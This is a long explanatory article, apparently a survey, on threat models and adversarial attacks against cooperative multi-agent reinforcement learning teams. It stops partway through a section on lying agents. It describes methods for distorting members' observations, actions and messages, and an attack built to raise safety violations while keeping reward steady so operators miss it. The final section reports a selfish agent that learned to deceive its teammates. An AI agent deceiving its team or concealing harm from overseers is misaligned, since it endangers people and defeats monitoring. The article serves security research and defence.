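# Insider and outsider threats to cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

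## What does a threat model for a cooperative learning team specify?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, the members of a team, learn together to earn one shared reward. Researchers have applied the method to traffic lights, voltage control in power grids, drone swarms and mobile-phone base stations.

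A team can fail in ways that a lone agent cannot, because its members depend on one another. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggested that the cooperation that makes a team stronger than separate agents also makes it more vulnerable when one member fails or is compromised. How vulnerable the team is depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Papers make very different assumptions about this, ranging from an attacker with a copy of every network weight to one that can only add noise to a sensor it cannot read. A threat model states these assumptions, which readers need in order to interpret any figure for the damage an attack does.

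### A team of two robots

Suppose two warehouse robots must lift a shelf that is too heavy for either alone. Each robot's camera covers a few squares of floor around it. At every step, a robot can move, lift or wait. The robots receive only a shared team reward, which is 1 if both lift at the same step and raise the shelf, and 0 if only one lifts and the shelf tips.

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks and defences in this field, defines it by seven items, $(I, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{\Omega_i\}, O, R)$. $I$ is the set of members, and $S$ is the set of states, in this case every possible arrangement of robots and shelf. $A_i$ is the set of actions open to member $i$. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given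 the present state and the actions of all members. $\Omega_i$ is the set of everything that member $i$'s camera could show, and $O$ determines what each camera shows in a given state. $R$ is the one reward that all members receive. The model is "partially observable" because each camera has a narrow view, and "decentralised" because each robot chooses its own actions.

Each member follows a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights, $\theta^i$ for member $i$. Lin and colleagues write the team's goal as the choice of weights $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^N$ that maximises

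$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_t(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the list of all members' actions. This sum is the return. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a lift at step 5 is worth 0.59 and a lift at step 10 only 0.35. An attacker who delays the lift by five steps has therefore cost the team about two fifths of its return, even though the shelf goes up in the end.

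Many methods for training such teams use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the members pool information, often through an extra network that takes in the full state. After training, each member acts on its own observations. Neither robot can then see the other's camera feed, and unless the designers add a check, nothing corrects a robot that is mistaken about what is happening on the floor.

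Three training algorithms and one test bed recur in the experiments. QMIX gives each member a network that estimates how good each of its actions would be, and a mixing network combines these estimates with the full state into one value for the team. The mixing network is constrained so that a rise in one member's value never lowers the team's, which lets each member pick its own best action after training. MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimisation, a method that improves a policy in small steps, to teams. During training, it evaluates the members' actions with a critic that can use the full state. MADDPG trains a policy for each member together with a critic that takes all members' observations and actions as input, and it also works for agents that compete. The test bed is SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat scenarios from a video game in which each member controls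 one unit with limited sight. As Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) explain in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, units in SMAC often win by firing together at the weakest enemy, so they must agree on which enemy that is.

A Dec-POMDP cannot represent an attacker because, as Standen and colleagues point out, all its agents receive the same reward, and an agent that wants the team to fail needs a different one. Lin and colleagues addressed this by freezing the other team members' policies and treating them as part of the environment. The attacker then has an ordinary single-agent learning problem, which is to choose the victim's actions so as to minimize the return. This formulation suits a team that has stopped learning, but it doesn't limit what the attacker may see or change, so researchers have to state those limits separately.

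### The parts of a threat model

Authors divide threat models into different parts. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, asks what needs protection, who the adversaries might be and what they can do. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective. To compare attacks on teams, it helps to split capability into point of access, timing and number of members reached. With knowledge and objective, this makes five entries.

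The point of access is whatever the attacker can change, such as a sensor reading, a message, a motor command, the surroundings, or the team's training data. For sensor attacks, researchers usually limit the size of the change and call this limit the budget. The attacker replaces an observation $o_i$ with $o_i + \delta_i$, and in the most common version no entry of $\delta_i$ may exceed a small number $\epsilon$ in magnitude. Andam and colleagues justify the limit by assuming that the attacker wants to escape detection, while Zhu and colleagues argue that such changes resemble ordinary sensor error. The limit is still an assumption, and an attacker who does not care about detection has no reason to stay within it.

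Threat models usually label an attacker white-box if it has the victims' network weights and black-box if it does not. Black-box attackers vary widely in their access. Some can train a substitute policy from scratch in the team's own training environment. Others watch what members see and do, and train an imitation from those pairs. Both design distortions against the substitute, because distortions that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task. Andam and colleagues studied attackers with even less access, first one who reads observations but never actions, and then one who reads nothing and can only write. Even this last attacker knows the size of the team and the length and numerical range of its observations. In their comparison of eight earlier papers, all eight attackers could see observations, actions and rewards, and five also had the policy.

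They argue that an attack that needs less knowledge applies to more systems, though it tends to do less harm. That holds if the attacks are otherwise alike, but they often aren't. Their blind attacker needs no view of the system, but by default it writes to the sensors of every member at once. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker with access to weights and observations, but it attacks only one member. Which attack is easier to carry out depends on the system, so calling one "black-box" isn't enough to show that it is easier.

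A threat model specifies whether an attack happens during training or after deployment. Attacks during training, called poisoning, aim to make the team learn the wrong policy. *Model and Method*, a 2022 paper on training-time attacks, warns that attacks at deployment may exaggerate the damage, because the learner never had a chance to anticipate the attacker. The threat model also specifies when the attacker acts within a single run. The attacker may act at every step or only at the few steps that matter, such as when both robots must lift.

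Lin and colleagues let the attacker reach a single member, chosen in advance, because an intruder may well get into only one machine in a distributed system. Zhu and colleagues let the attacker reach up to $m$ members, picked at random so that a lucky choice of victim does not inflate the result. They also prove an upper bound on the extra safety cost an attack can add, which grows with the square of $m$ but only in proportion to the budget $\epsilon$. Real damage may stay far below this bound, but it is a reason to report the number of members separately from the size of the distortion. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker picks $k$ members at the start of each run from records of the team's past behaviour, without seeing the policies. The paper shows that this choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large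 case quickly.

In most experiments, the attacker aims to lower the team's return. In the survey by Standen and colleagues, 27 of the cited papers give the attacker an aim of this kind, stated in terms of reward. In 15 the attacker aims only to change the victim's behaviour, in four to steer it towards a particular state, and in three to force a particular action (a few papers count under more than one heading). An attacker need not intend to harm the team. The survey describes one adversarial agent that learned to maximise its own reward and harmed the others as a side effect. Zhu and colleagues study an attacker who leaves the return nearly untouched but raises the number of safety violations. With the two robots, the shelves would arrive on time while the robots passed too close to people, and an operator who watched only the delivery figures would not notice.

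### Outsiders, insiders and faults

An outsider controls no team member but acts through sensors, the communication channel, or the surroundings, for example by shining a laser into a robot's camera. An insider decides what at least one member does or sends, for example by installing new control software on a robot. A worn motor that leaves a robot unable to lift is neither, because nobody intends the failure, but the robot's teammate is still left with a useless partner.

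A team member is honest while it follows the team's policy on uncorrupted inputs. It is compromised once an attacker controls its inputs, messages or actions, or a fault corrupts them. Harm that comes through a member's own behaviour is an internal threat, whether an insider or a malfunction causes it. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction, while still appearing to work.

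Some researchers see little point in separating attacks from faults. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes flawed sensors, inaccurate sensors and malicious distortion together as observation uncertainty, alongside uncertainty about actions and about the environment. This grouping is sensible for training, since a policy that copes with the worst reading inside the budget also copes with a random error of the same size. It is less useful for judging risk. Engineers can estimate from service records how often a camera fails, and its failures are not timed to happen while the shelf is in the air. An attacker might wait for that moment, and can also change its method once the operator installs a defence.

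When an outsider manipulates a member's sensor input, the attack has features of both an outsider and an insider threat. Zhu and colleagues call such a member "compromised", although the attacker has changed only its observations, and they contrast this with attacks that need direct control of a member. The robot's software is intact and it follows the policy it learned, but it lifts at the wrong moment because its camera shows the shelf in the wrong place. The attacker has only an outsider's access, but the harm reaches the team from within, and the second robot cannot easily tell a deceived partner from a hostile one. Lin and colleagues found that distorted observations can do nearly as much damage as direct control.

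Insider and outsider attacks still differ in two ways. An insider can make a team member do anything it is able to do, while an outsider can cause only the actions that a permitted distortion will trigger. Lin and colleagues' search for a distortion sometimes failed when the member valued the target action much less than the one it would have chosen. The attacks also need different remedies. If an outsider distorts what the robot sees, inspecting its software would reveal nothing wrong, but a second camera might reveal the distortion.

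### Five ways to reach a team

Standen and colleagues sort attacks by what they call attack vectors, the means by which an attacker reaches its target. They count five.

- Action perturbation changes what a member does after its policy has chosen. The network's output is "lift" and the motor receives "wait".
- Observation perturbation changes what a member perceives. It includes small changes across a whole image, large changes confined to one patch, and natural changes such as a rotated camera.
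- Communication perturbation intercepts a message between members and alters it, so that "ready" arrives as "not ready".
- Malicious communications are new messages that an adversary composes and sends itself. It needs no power to intercept anything, only a place on the channel.
- Natural adversarial examples are situations that arise from legal moves in the environment. A third robot parks in a spot that the pair never met in training, and the pair stops cooperating.

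Attack vectors can span both the outsider and insider categories. An outsider can alter a message in transit, but it still arrives under a trusted sender's name. A malicious message may come from a hijacked member or from an outsider who has gained access to the channel. Natural adversarial examples also do not require control of any team member. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who places their own agent in a shared space. This agent takes no direct part in the victims' task, and the attacker manipulates neither the victims nor the environment.

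Standen and colleagues call natural adversarial examples the most feasible of the five vectors, but also the most difficult to carry out and the least effective. The ranking by effectiveness is a judgement. Later in the survey, they say only that they believe direct inputs do more harm than indirect ones, and they ask for research to measure the difference.

They also look for a mathematical model that can represent an attacker. A stochastic game, which allows each agent its own reward, can represent hostile messages and actions but not distorted sensor readings. So they add three settings for each team member: how far an attacker may change a reading, which parts of the reading it may change, and in which states it may attack. A similar model covers changes to actions, without the choice of parts. These settings express much of a threat model as numbers that readers could compare across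 papers.

### What the survey counted

The survey's picture of the field depends on its search method. Two keyword searches of ten leading conferences from 2010 onwards found 160 papers on reinforcement learning and 88 on multi-agent learning. A further search found 147 papers that cite three well-known ones. The total was 350, presumably after duplicates were removed. To be included, a paper had to use an attack on a system that had finished training, or a defence against such an attack. The system had to be either a single-agent deep reinforcement learner that no longer learns or a cooperative group whose members can act separately. Papers shorter than five pages and papers without experiments were excluded. That left 85 papers, and a closer reading reduced them to 57.

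Poisoning is therefore missing altogether. Theory without experiments is missing too, and malfunctions are left out because the authors define an attack as intentional manipulation. Most of what remains is about single agents, and the authors say that they found few attacks and defences for teams. All seven action attacks in their table targeted a single-agent algorithm. They found two papers on malicious communications and two on communication perturbation, one of which concerned image recognition and involved no reinforcement learning. Their five vectors are best read as possible kinds of attack, several of which almost no one had tried on a team by early 2023.

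The journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025. Its abstract still concerns attacks at execution time, but it presents one modelling framework where the preprint had two. Work on messages has grown since the preprint. Xue, Qiu and colleagues, whose attack the survey already covers, trained a model to generate the most harmful messages. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied which victim and message an attacker should choose, and when to attack.

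Schroeder de Witt's newer taxonomy covers systems whose agents may have goals of their own, keep information private and talk in free-form language. A team with one shared reward is only a special case. The taxonomy focuses on threats that arise between agents, such as secret collusion, attacks in which each agent's part looks harmless, and privacy breaches that spread from one agent to the next. The survey's classification leaves out collusion because each of its five vectors describes how an adversary reaches a target. Honest members of a team with a single reward have no motive to collude against it, so this gap matters mainly when an attacker controls several members at once. Schroeder de Witt also raises a practical problem that the five vectors leave out. Agents today often run under the credentials of a person or a service, and after a chain of delegated tasks it can be impossible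 to establish which agent did what. If a team has an insider that can't be identified, the operator may have to shut down every member instead of replacing one.

### The threat models side by side

The table arranges the main threat models by access and knowledge. "Practice" means the chance to try actions against the team, or a copy of it, and see what happens.

| Attacker | What it can change | What it must know | When | Example |
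|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Sensor readings of a few random members | The members' policies and the full state | Deployment | Zhu and colleagues |
| Outsider | Sensor readings of one member | That member's weights and observations, plus practice | Deployment | Lin and colleagues |
| Outsider | Sensor readings of some or all members | Observations only | Deployment | Andam and colleagues, first attack |
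| Outsider | Sensor readings of some or all members | Team size, length and range of observations | Deployment | Andam and colleagues, second attack |
| Outsider | The behaviour of its own agent in a shared space | The victims' task and kind of algorithm | Deployment | *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| Outsider on the channel, or insider | Messages | No weights | Deployment | Xue and colleagues |
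| Insider | All actions of one member | Practice, no weights | Deployment | Lin and colleagues, first step of the attack |
| Insider | Actions that members try out while learning | Usually observations, actions and rewards | Training | *Model and Method* |
| None (malfunction) | Whatever breaks | Nothing | Either | *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* |

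Every row describes something an attacker or a fault could do to a team in a simulator. Whether anyone could do it to a working system depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does anyone run a learned team in this field? Papers on attacks tend to open with a list of applications, and many of the works they cite are themselves research.
2. Can the attacker get the access? Andam and colleagues say openly that they take the power to alter observations as given and do not ask how an attacker would obtain it.
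3. Can the attacker get the knowledge and the practice? Their first attack can work with observations from as few as 1,000 steps, which a patient eavesdropper might collect. Weights, or a faithful simulator to rehearse in, are harder to come by.
4. What does the attacker gain? A lower return is an experimenter's measure. A real attacker wants money, delay or injury, and may have a cheaper way to get it.
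5. Which existing controls stand in the way? Schroeder de Witt lists encryption, authentication and the rule of least privilege, under which each party receives only the access that its task requires. Few of the experiments include any of them.

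## What can an outsider do by altering what members observe?

An outsider who can write to a member's sensors looks for the change, within its budget, that shifts the member's decision the most. Andam and colleagues describe the usual white-box version of this search, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{minimise}\quad p_i(o_i + \delta_i)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |\delta_{i,k}| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every entry } k.$$

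Here $p_i(o_i + \delta_i)$ is the probability that member $i$, shown the distorted observation, chooses the same action it would have chosen on the true one. The condition on the right is the budget.

A small budget can have a large effect because an observation has many entries. Suppose a warehouse robot receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1 and decides whether to lift by adding them up, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. If each number can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.05$, random changes of that size mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.25. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can push every number in the harmful direction and move the total by 2.5. For small changes, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. Anyone who has the network can compute its gradient. In projected gradient descent, a common method,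 the attacker takes a small step along the gradient, cuts back any entry that has changed by more than $\epsilon$, and repeats.

To do serious damage, an attacker has to know which wrong action to cause, because a wrong action by one member does not always hurt the team. If two robots must lift a shelf together, one can wait a step while the other is still crossing the floor without delaying the lift. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in their first trials, where they used a one-step gradient method to push a single StarCraft unit away from its preferred action. The team still won 28.7% of its games, compared with 3.4% when the same unit acted at random.

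### The two-step attack of 2020

Lin and colleagues described their work as the first study of cooperative teams under attack. They trained a team with QMIX on the SMAC map 2s3z, where two Stalker units and three Zealot units fight an equal force. The attacker could distort the observations of one Stalker.

In the first step, the attacker works out which actions would hurt the team most. Lin and colleagues did this by training a new policy for the victim with reinforcement learning to make the team's reward as low as possible. An attacker could instead choose the action that the victim's network or the mixing network rates lowest, but the mixing network is trained on the assumption that every member picks its best action, so its estimates become unreliable once a member misbehaves. To compare ways of choosing actions, the researchers controlled the Stalker directly for 500 games with each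 method.

| How the attacker chooses the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest value according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest value according to the Stalker's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy that avoids actions hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

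The second step replaces direct control with a distorted observation. Some actions are hard to induce because the victim's network scores them far below its highest-scoring action. Training therefore penalizes the policy in the last row of the table by an amount that grows with the square of this gap. The policy learns to choose hard-to-induce actions only when they do the most harm.

The attack was also difficult because the Stalker's observation has only 96 entries, far fewer than an image has pixels, and many of them affect all actions alike. Raising the unit's own health reading, for example, raises the value of every action and leaves their ranking unchanged. Lin and colleagues solved this by looking for two entries that, when changed together, raise the value of the target action and lower the others. They applied the change and repeated the process until the network chose the target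 action. If that failed, they tried again with larger steps.

Over 100 games, the complete attack reduced the team's average reward by 10.62, from 20 to about 9.4, and the team won no games. Direct control with the same learned policy had reduced the reward by 10.65. The paper gives the win rate without an attack as 98.9% in the abstract and 99.8% in the results, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. The changes to the observation, which has 96 entries ranging from −1 to 1, added up to 8.33 on average. Their total size had no fixed limit and was larger at some steps.

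The deceived Stalker left its team at the start and hid until the others were nearly dead. Then it walked towards the enemy and usually died as well. When the attacker merely chose the lowest-rated actions, the Stalker hid and survived.

These figures reflect the map as much as the attack. A Stalker acting at random reduced the team's reward by 8.90 points, about 84% of the reduction from the best attack. In an even fight of five against five, losing one useful unit nearly decides the result. A larger team, or one with an easier task, could be less affected by a bad member.

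### Imitating the victims

The second step of this attack requires the victim's weights. Lin and colleagues suggested that an attacker without them could build a replica of the victim's network and use it to design the distortions. Chen, Wang and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind, AdapAM, in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025).

The attacker records what each member observes and does, then trains an imitator for each one. It also trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the imitator's actions from the real member's, and improves the imitator until the discriminator can no longer do so. The attacker has full access to the imitator, so it can use gradients to find a small change to the observation that makes the imitator choose a given action. It then adds the same change to the real member's observation, relying on the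 imitator and the real member being similar enough to make the same mistake.

The attacker also chooses a new victim at every step. Based on the state of the game, a separate policy picks a member and then a harmful action for it. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on teams trained with QMIX in eight environments, and re-ran the 2020 attack alongside it. The table shows the share of games won on the four SMAC maps, with the attacker active at every step. Three of the map names include the number of units on each side; "bane_vs_bane" is another large battle.

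| SMAC map | No attack | Lin and colleagues' attack | AdapAM | Random noise on every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 8m | 100% | 32% | 0% | 6% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 43% | 22% | 16% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 47% | 28% | 23% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 2020 attack never reduced the team's win rate to zero, and it had the least effect on the largest maps. They ran it for comparison with their own attack, AdapAM, so they had little reason to tune it, but the results are consistent with 2s3z being an unusually fragile test. AdapAM was also weaker on the two large maps, where adding random noise to every member's observations did more harm. That noise was two to nearly three times as large as AdapAM's changes, so the comparison does not show that noise is more effective when the changes are the same size.

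Chen and colleagues call their setting "strict black-box". The attacker has no access to the weights, but it sees the environment's state and the team's reward, and it may override members' actions while the attacker trains. It distorts only one member's observations at a time, but it can switch to any member at the next step. It therefore needs write access to all of them, whereas Lin and colleagues' white-box attacker needs access to only one.

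### Making members disagree

An attacker who sees observations but not actions cannot build an imitator, because it doesn't know how the members responded. Andam and colleagues asked whether such an attacker could still do damage. They proposed attacking the agreement between members instead of their individual decisions.

An attacker may do more harm by making members' observations disagree than by misleading all members in the same way. In SMAC, if every unit mistakes the same healthy enemy for the weakest one, the units still fire together and kill it. If each unit picks a different enemy, the damage spreads out and all the enemies survive to shoot back. Similarly, two robots that see the shelf in different places will take hold of it at different points.

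To measure agreement, the attacker trains a network $f$ that predicts one member's observation from everyone else's. The prediction error, averaged over $n$ members, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| f(o_{-i}) - o_i \right\|_2^2,$$

where $o_{-i}$ stands for the observations of all members except $i$. When members see related things, the error is low. The attacker then freezes $f$ and uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to find the distortions, within the budget, that make the error as large as possible. Andam and colleagues call this the Misalign attack. It never uses the victims' policies, but it needs the observations of the whole team at every step.

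Their other attacker can only add numbers to observations and cannot read anything. It pushes the members' observations in directions at right angles to one another. Opposite directions would separate two members better, but three or more directions cannot all be opposite to one another. The attacker takes the directions from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows are at right angles. For two robots with four sensor readings each, the rows could be (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which are at right angles because multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. The attacker multiplies each row by $\epsilon$ so that every push uses the whole budget. It can compute the pushes before the team starts work.

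Andam and colleagues tried both attacks on 22 tasks, mostly against teams trained with MAPPO. In ten of the tasks, three or four members gather food on a grid. Another six have four robots fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse, and the last six are StarCraft battles with teams of 5 to 27. They compared the results with three other attacks. A white-box attacker used the formula at the start of this section, and an imitation attacker used the same formula with a copied policy. The third attack was random noise, for which they tried five kinds and kept the most damaging one at each budget.

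On the foraging tasks, one of the two new attacks equalled or beat imitation in six out of ten cases. Returns fell fastest where all members had to act on a piece of food at once. In the warehouse, the attacks came close to imitation in all but one task, and the Hadamard attack consistently beat random noise. The Misalign attack worked better there when the robots could see further, because their views had more in common, which gave the network more to learn from.

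The StarCraft results were more mixed. Misalign beat imitation at many budgets in five of the six battles, all except protoss_5_vs_5, and came very close to the white-box attack in two of those five. The Hadamard attack did little or no better than noise on protoss_5_vs_5 and on the two largest all-marine battles, 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m. This is possibly because two long random patterns of +1s and −1s are already almost at right angles, so making the angle exact gains little. But the attack did beat noise in the warehouse, where the observations are just as long. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the attacks work than that disagreement is why they work.

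Both attacks can also target part of the team. The attacker picks the members whose observations are easiest to predict from the other members' observations, assuming that they carry the information most members share. Misalign stayed strong when it targeted at least half the team. For the Hadamard attack, choosing victims this way instead of at random cut returns by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 points in the other two groups. However, the attacker must then read observations to choose its victims, which removes the Hadamard attack's main advantage.

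Andam and colleagues also measured delay, which they consider a more plausible goal than stopping a team altogether. In one foraging task, Misalign made episodes 286% longer at a budget of 0.75, the largest they tried. At a budget of 0.1, the change in episode length ranged from a 34% increase to a 6% decrease.

### Harm that the reward does not show

Many teams have to stay safe as well as do their job. Developers can train them with a second signal, the safety cost, which adds up penalties for breaking safety rules and must stay below a threshold. Zhu and colleagues studied whether an outsider could raise this cost without lowering the reward.

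Honest members make this harder, because they may compensate. Imagine that the two robots are carrying the shelf past a worker and a distorted camera makes one of them veer towards him. The other can pull back and cancel part of the movement. Zhu and colleagues' attacker takes this into account by solving

$$\max_{a_M}\ \min_{\nu_U}\ Q(s,\ a_M,\ a_U + \nu_U).$$

$Q$ is a critic's prediction of future safety cost in state $s$. The attacker chooses actions $a_M$ for the compromised members, $a_U$ are the honest members' planned actions, and $\nu_U$ are the small corrections the honest members might make. The attacker assumes the most helpful corrections and picks the actions that remain most dangerous despite them. It then distorts the compromised members' observations until their policies choose actions close to those. A variant uses the critic for reward instead, to find dangerous behaviour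 that also earns high reward.

In one test, six members shared control of a simulated robot-hand task, and the attacker distorted the observations of three of them with a budget of 0.06. The members had learned with a version of MAPPO that penalises unsafe behaviour. Without an attack, they earned a reward of 618.7 at a safety cost of zero. Under attack, the cost rose to 21.4 and the reward rose to 626.6. Safety rules prevent some behaviour that earns reward, so breaking them can increase the reward. This attack models the honest members' corrections, whereas an earlier attack that ignores them raised the cost to 18.6. Both costs varied by more than 9 points, so the evidence that modelling the corrections helps is weaker than the evidence that the team is vulnerable.

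A second team, trained with an algorithm called MACPO, initially had a cost of 66.1. The attack on three members raised it to 129.8, and random noise raised it to 128.8. But the reward fell from 526.3 to 497.4 under noise, while it rose to 537.6 under the attack. An operator who watched the reward might have noticed the noise but not the attack, so the attacker's knowledge served mainly to hide the harm here.

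With two or three compromised members, the attack was strongest at a distortion budget of about 0.06 and became less effective beyond it. It did more damage when it reached more members. In the MAPPO test, the damage rose from 8.3 with one compromised member to 21.4 with three, well short of the ninefold growth that the paper's upper bound would permit. The attack also took about 0.6 seconds of computing per step, which works in a simulator that pauses for the result but is too slow for a physical hand that keeps moving.

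### Attacking observations and actions together

*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) gives a white-box attacker even more power. The attacker distorts what members observe and then alters the actions they choose in response, which makes it partly an insider. The aim was to find out whether combining the two changes has more effect than either alone.

They tested it on teams of three and six predators chasing prey in a simple two-dimensional world. The teams had learned with MADDPG or with FACMAC, a related algorithm in which the members share one critic. At each time step, the attacker took gradient steps towards actions that the critic scored low and that differed from what the members would normally do. It could change each observation entry by up to 0.02 and each action entry by up to 0.05. They ran 2,500 episodes for every setting.

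The damage was small. The largest drop in reward on an ordinary team was 9.90%, from 194.66 to 175.38, when the attacker altered the observations of all three members of a FACMAC team. With three of six members attacked, a larger FACMAC team lost 4.81% and a MADDPG team lost 0.50%. Guo and colleagues attribute the MADDPG result to poor training, since that team earned little reward even before the attack.

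Random changes to observations and actions, within the same limits, reduced the three-member FACMAC team's average reward to 177.22. Rewards varied by about 90 points between episodes, so each average is uncertain by roughly two points, and the full attack's advantage over noise may be due to chance. When only observations were changed, random noise reduced the reward to 180.58, while an attacker using gradients, with full access to the networks, reduced it only to 189.20.

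Guo and colleagues also attacked teams that had extra training against distorted observations or hostile actions. When all three members were attacked, the MADDPG teams with this training lost between 6.55% and 6.96% of their reward, compared with 5.44% for the team without it. Guo and colleagues suggest that a better-trained team gives the attacker more accurate gradients. The difference of 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points is too small to establish that the training made these teams more vulnerable, but the training clearly did not protect them.

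### Is this kind of attack realistic?

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) call observation attacks "highly impractical". They argue that someone attacking a self-driving car would need the weights of the car's network and have to alter the camera image pixel by pixel at every moment. They prefer to model an attacker who controls one agent and harms the others through its behaviour.

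Chen and colleagues, by contrast, regard control over a member's actions as a strong assumption that rarely holds in practice, and see distorted observations as the realistic case. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that bounded distortions are closer to the sensor interference a deployed system might face. Which kind of access is easier to get depends on the system, since an attacker can join traffic in their own car but cannot add a robot to a locked warehouse.

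Li and colleagues object that these attacks require too much knowledge and access. Later work has weakened the objection about knowledge, since Chen and colleagues' attacker has no access to the weights and Andam and colleagues' attackers do not even see actions. Li and colleagues also make a generous assumption, that their attacker sees the state and its reward while it trains in a simulator.

Zhu and colleagues defend white-box research on different grounds, as an audit in which designers assume the best-informed attacker to learn how much damage is possible. But experiments show that full knowledge doesn't reliably lead to the worst possible distortion. Guo and colleagues' gradient attack on observations did less harm than noise. The white-box attacker in Andam and colleagues' comparison only makes the preferred action less likely, and Lin and colleagues had already found that causing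 errors this way is a poor way to do damage. So although a large drop in performance in such an audit proves that the team is fragile at that attack budget, a small drop may only mean that the search for an attack was poor.

The objection about access remains unanswered. Andam and colleagues compare their attackers to someone who intercepts data in transit or feeds false signals to a satellite-navigation or lidar receiver, and Chen and colleagues mention sticking a patch on a camera. But both papers, like Lin and colleagues' earlier one, assume that the attacker can inject a chosen distortion, and they measure its effect in a simulator. None of the three shows how an attacker would gain that ability against a working team.

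The form of the observations makes this gap wider than it looks. A SMAC unit receives a finished list of numbers, such as the distance and health of each enemy, rather than a camera image, and the attacker edits entries on that list. A patch or a laser acts on the sensor, before software has turned its signal into such a list, so the attacker would have to work out which physical change produces the desired numbers. Some entries have no outside source. In the network that Lin and colleagues attacked, the most influential entry was the unit's own health, which on a robot would correspond to something like an internal battery gauge.

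An attacker who can rewrite that gauge is probably already running code on the robot, and may be able to command its motors directly. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, altering observations and controlling actions directly did almost exactly the same damage. Such an attacker would therefore distort observations mainly to avoid detection, since the robot's policy would pass any inspection.

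## What happens when messages between members are altered or forged?

Each member of a team sees only part of the scene, so many teams let their members exchange messages while they work. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained six simulated robots to cover one half of a divided map. Messages raised the robots' average return from 38.9 to 52.9. On an undivided map the gain was small, from 63.2 to 67.1.

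Designers can fix the format of a message in advance, for example "shelf at square 14", or have members send their raw observations. Other teams learn what to send. In a method called DIAL, designers connect the members' networks directly during training, so the receiver's mistakes also adjust what the sender transmits. In CommNet, another common method, members share aggregated outputs from the middle layers of their networks. A learned message may look like (0.31, −1.20, 0.07), and nobody chose what each number means.

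Learned messages are harder to check. A program can reject a message that places a shelf at square 900 if the floor has only 400 squares, but it has no such rule for a learned vector. Standen and colleagues note in their survey that people may be unable to read these messages, so an attacker might replace one entirely instead of changing it slightly. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) proposes symbolic messages that people can read, although a readable message can still be false.

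### Three attackers

Suppose robot A tells robot B that the shelf is at square 14. One attacker intercepts the message on the network and changes 14 to 41. A second attacker sends B its own message under A's name. A third has taken over A and sends "square 41" in the ordinary way.

Integrity protection lets the receiver detect messages altered in transit. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and drops the message if the codes differ. Authentication stops forgery by requiring proof that someone with the claimed sender's key produced the message. The same code often does both jobs, but only if each pair of robots has its own key or each robot signs with its own. If the whole team shares one key, a hijacked robot can pose as any of the others.

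Neither control stops a hijacked A from sending false messages, because A holds the right key and can give them a valid code. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that encryption has the same weakness, since an attacker can hack a member and change its messages before it sends them.

These controls also do not help when an attacker blocks a message. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses this problem by training an adversary to find and block the most important channels, then retraining the team under those conditions so that it relies less on any single channel.

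### Members that lie

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team, froze its policies, and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward. This agent learned to lie to its teammates, although it was not rewarded for harming them. In the two coverage tasks, six agents earn reward by entering squares that no one has visited. In path planning, 16 agents must each reach a goal, and no two can occupy the same square. The table shows the average return per agent when the selfish agent is silent and when it can send messages.

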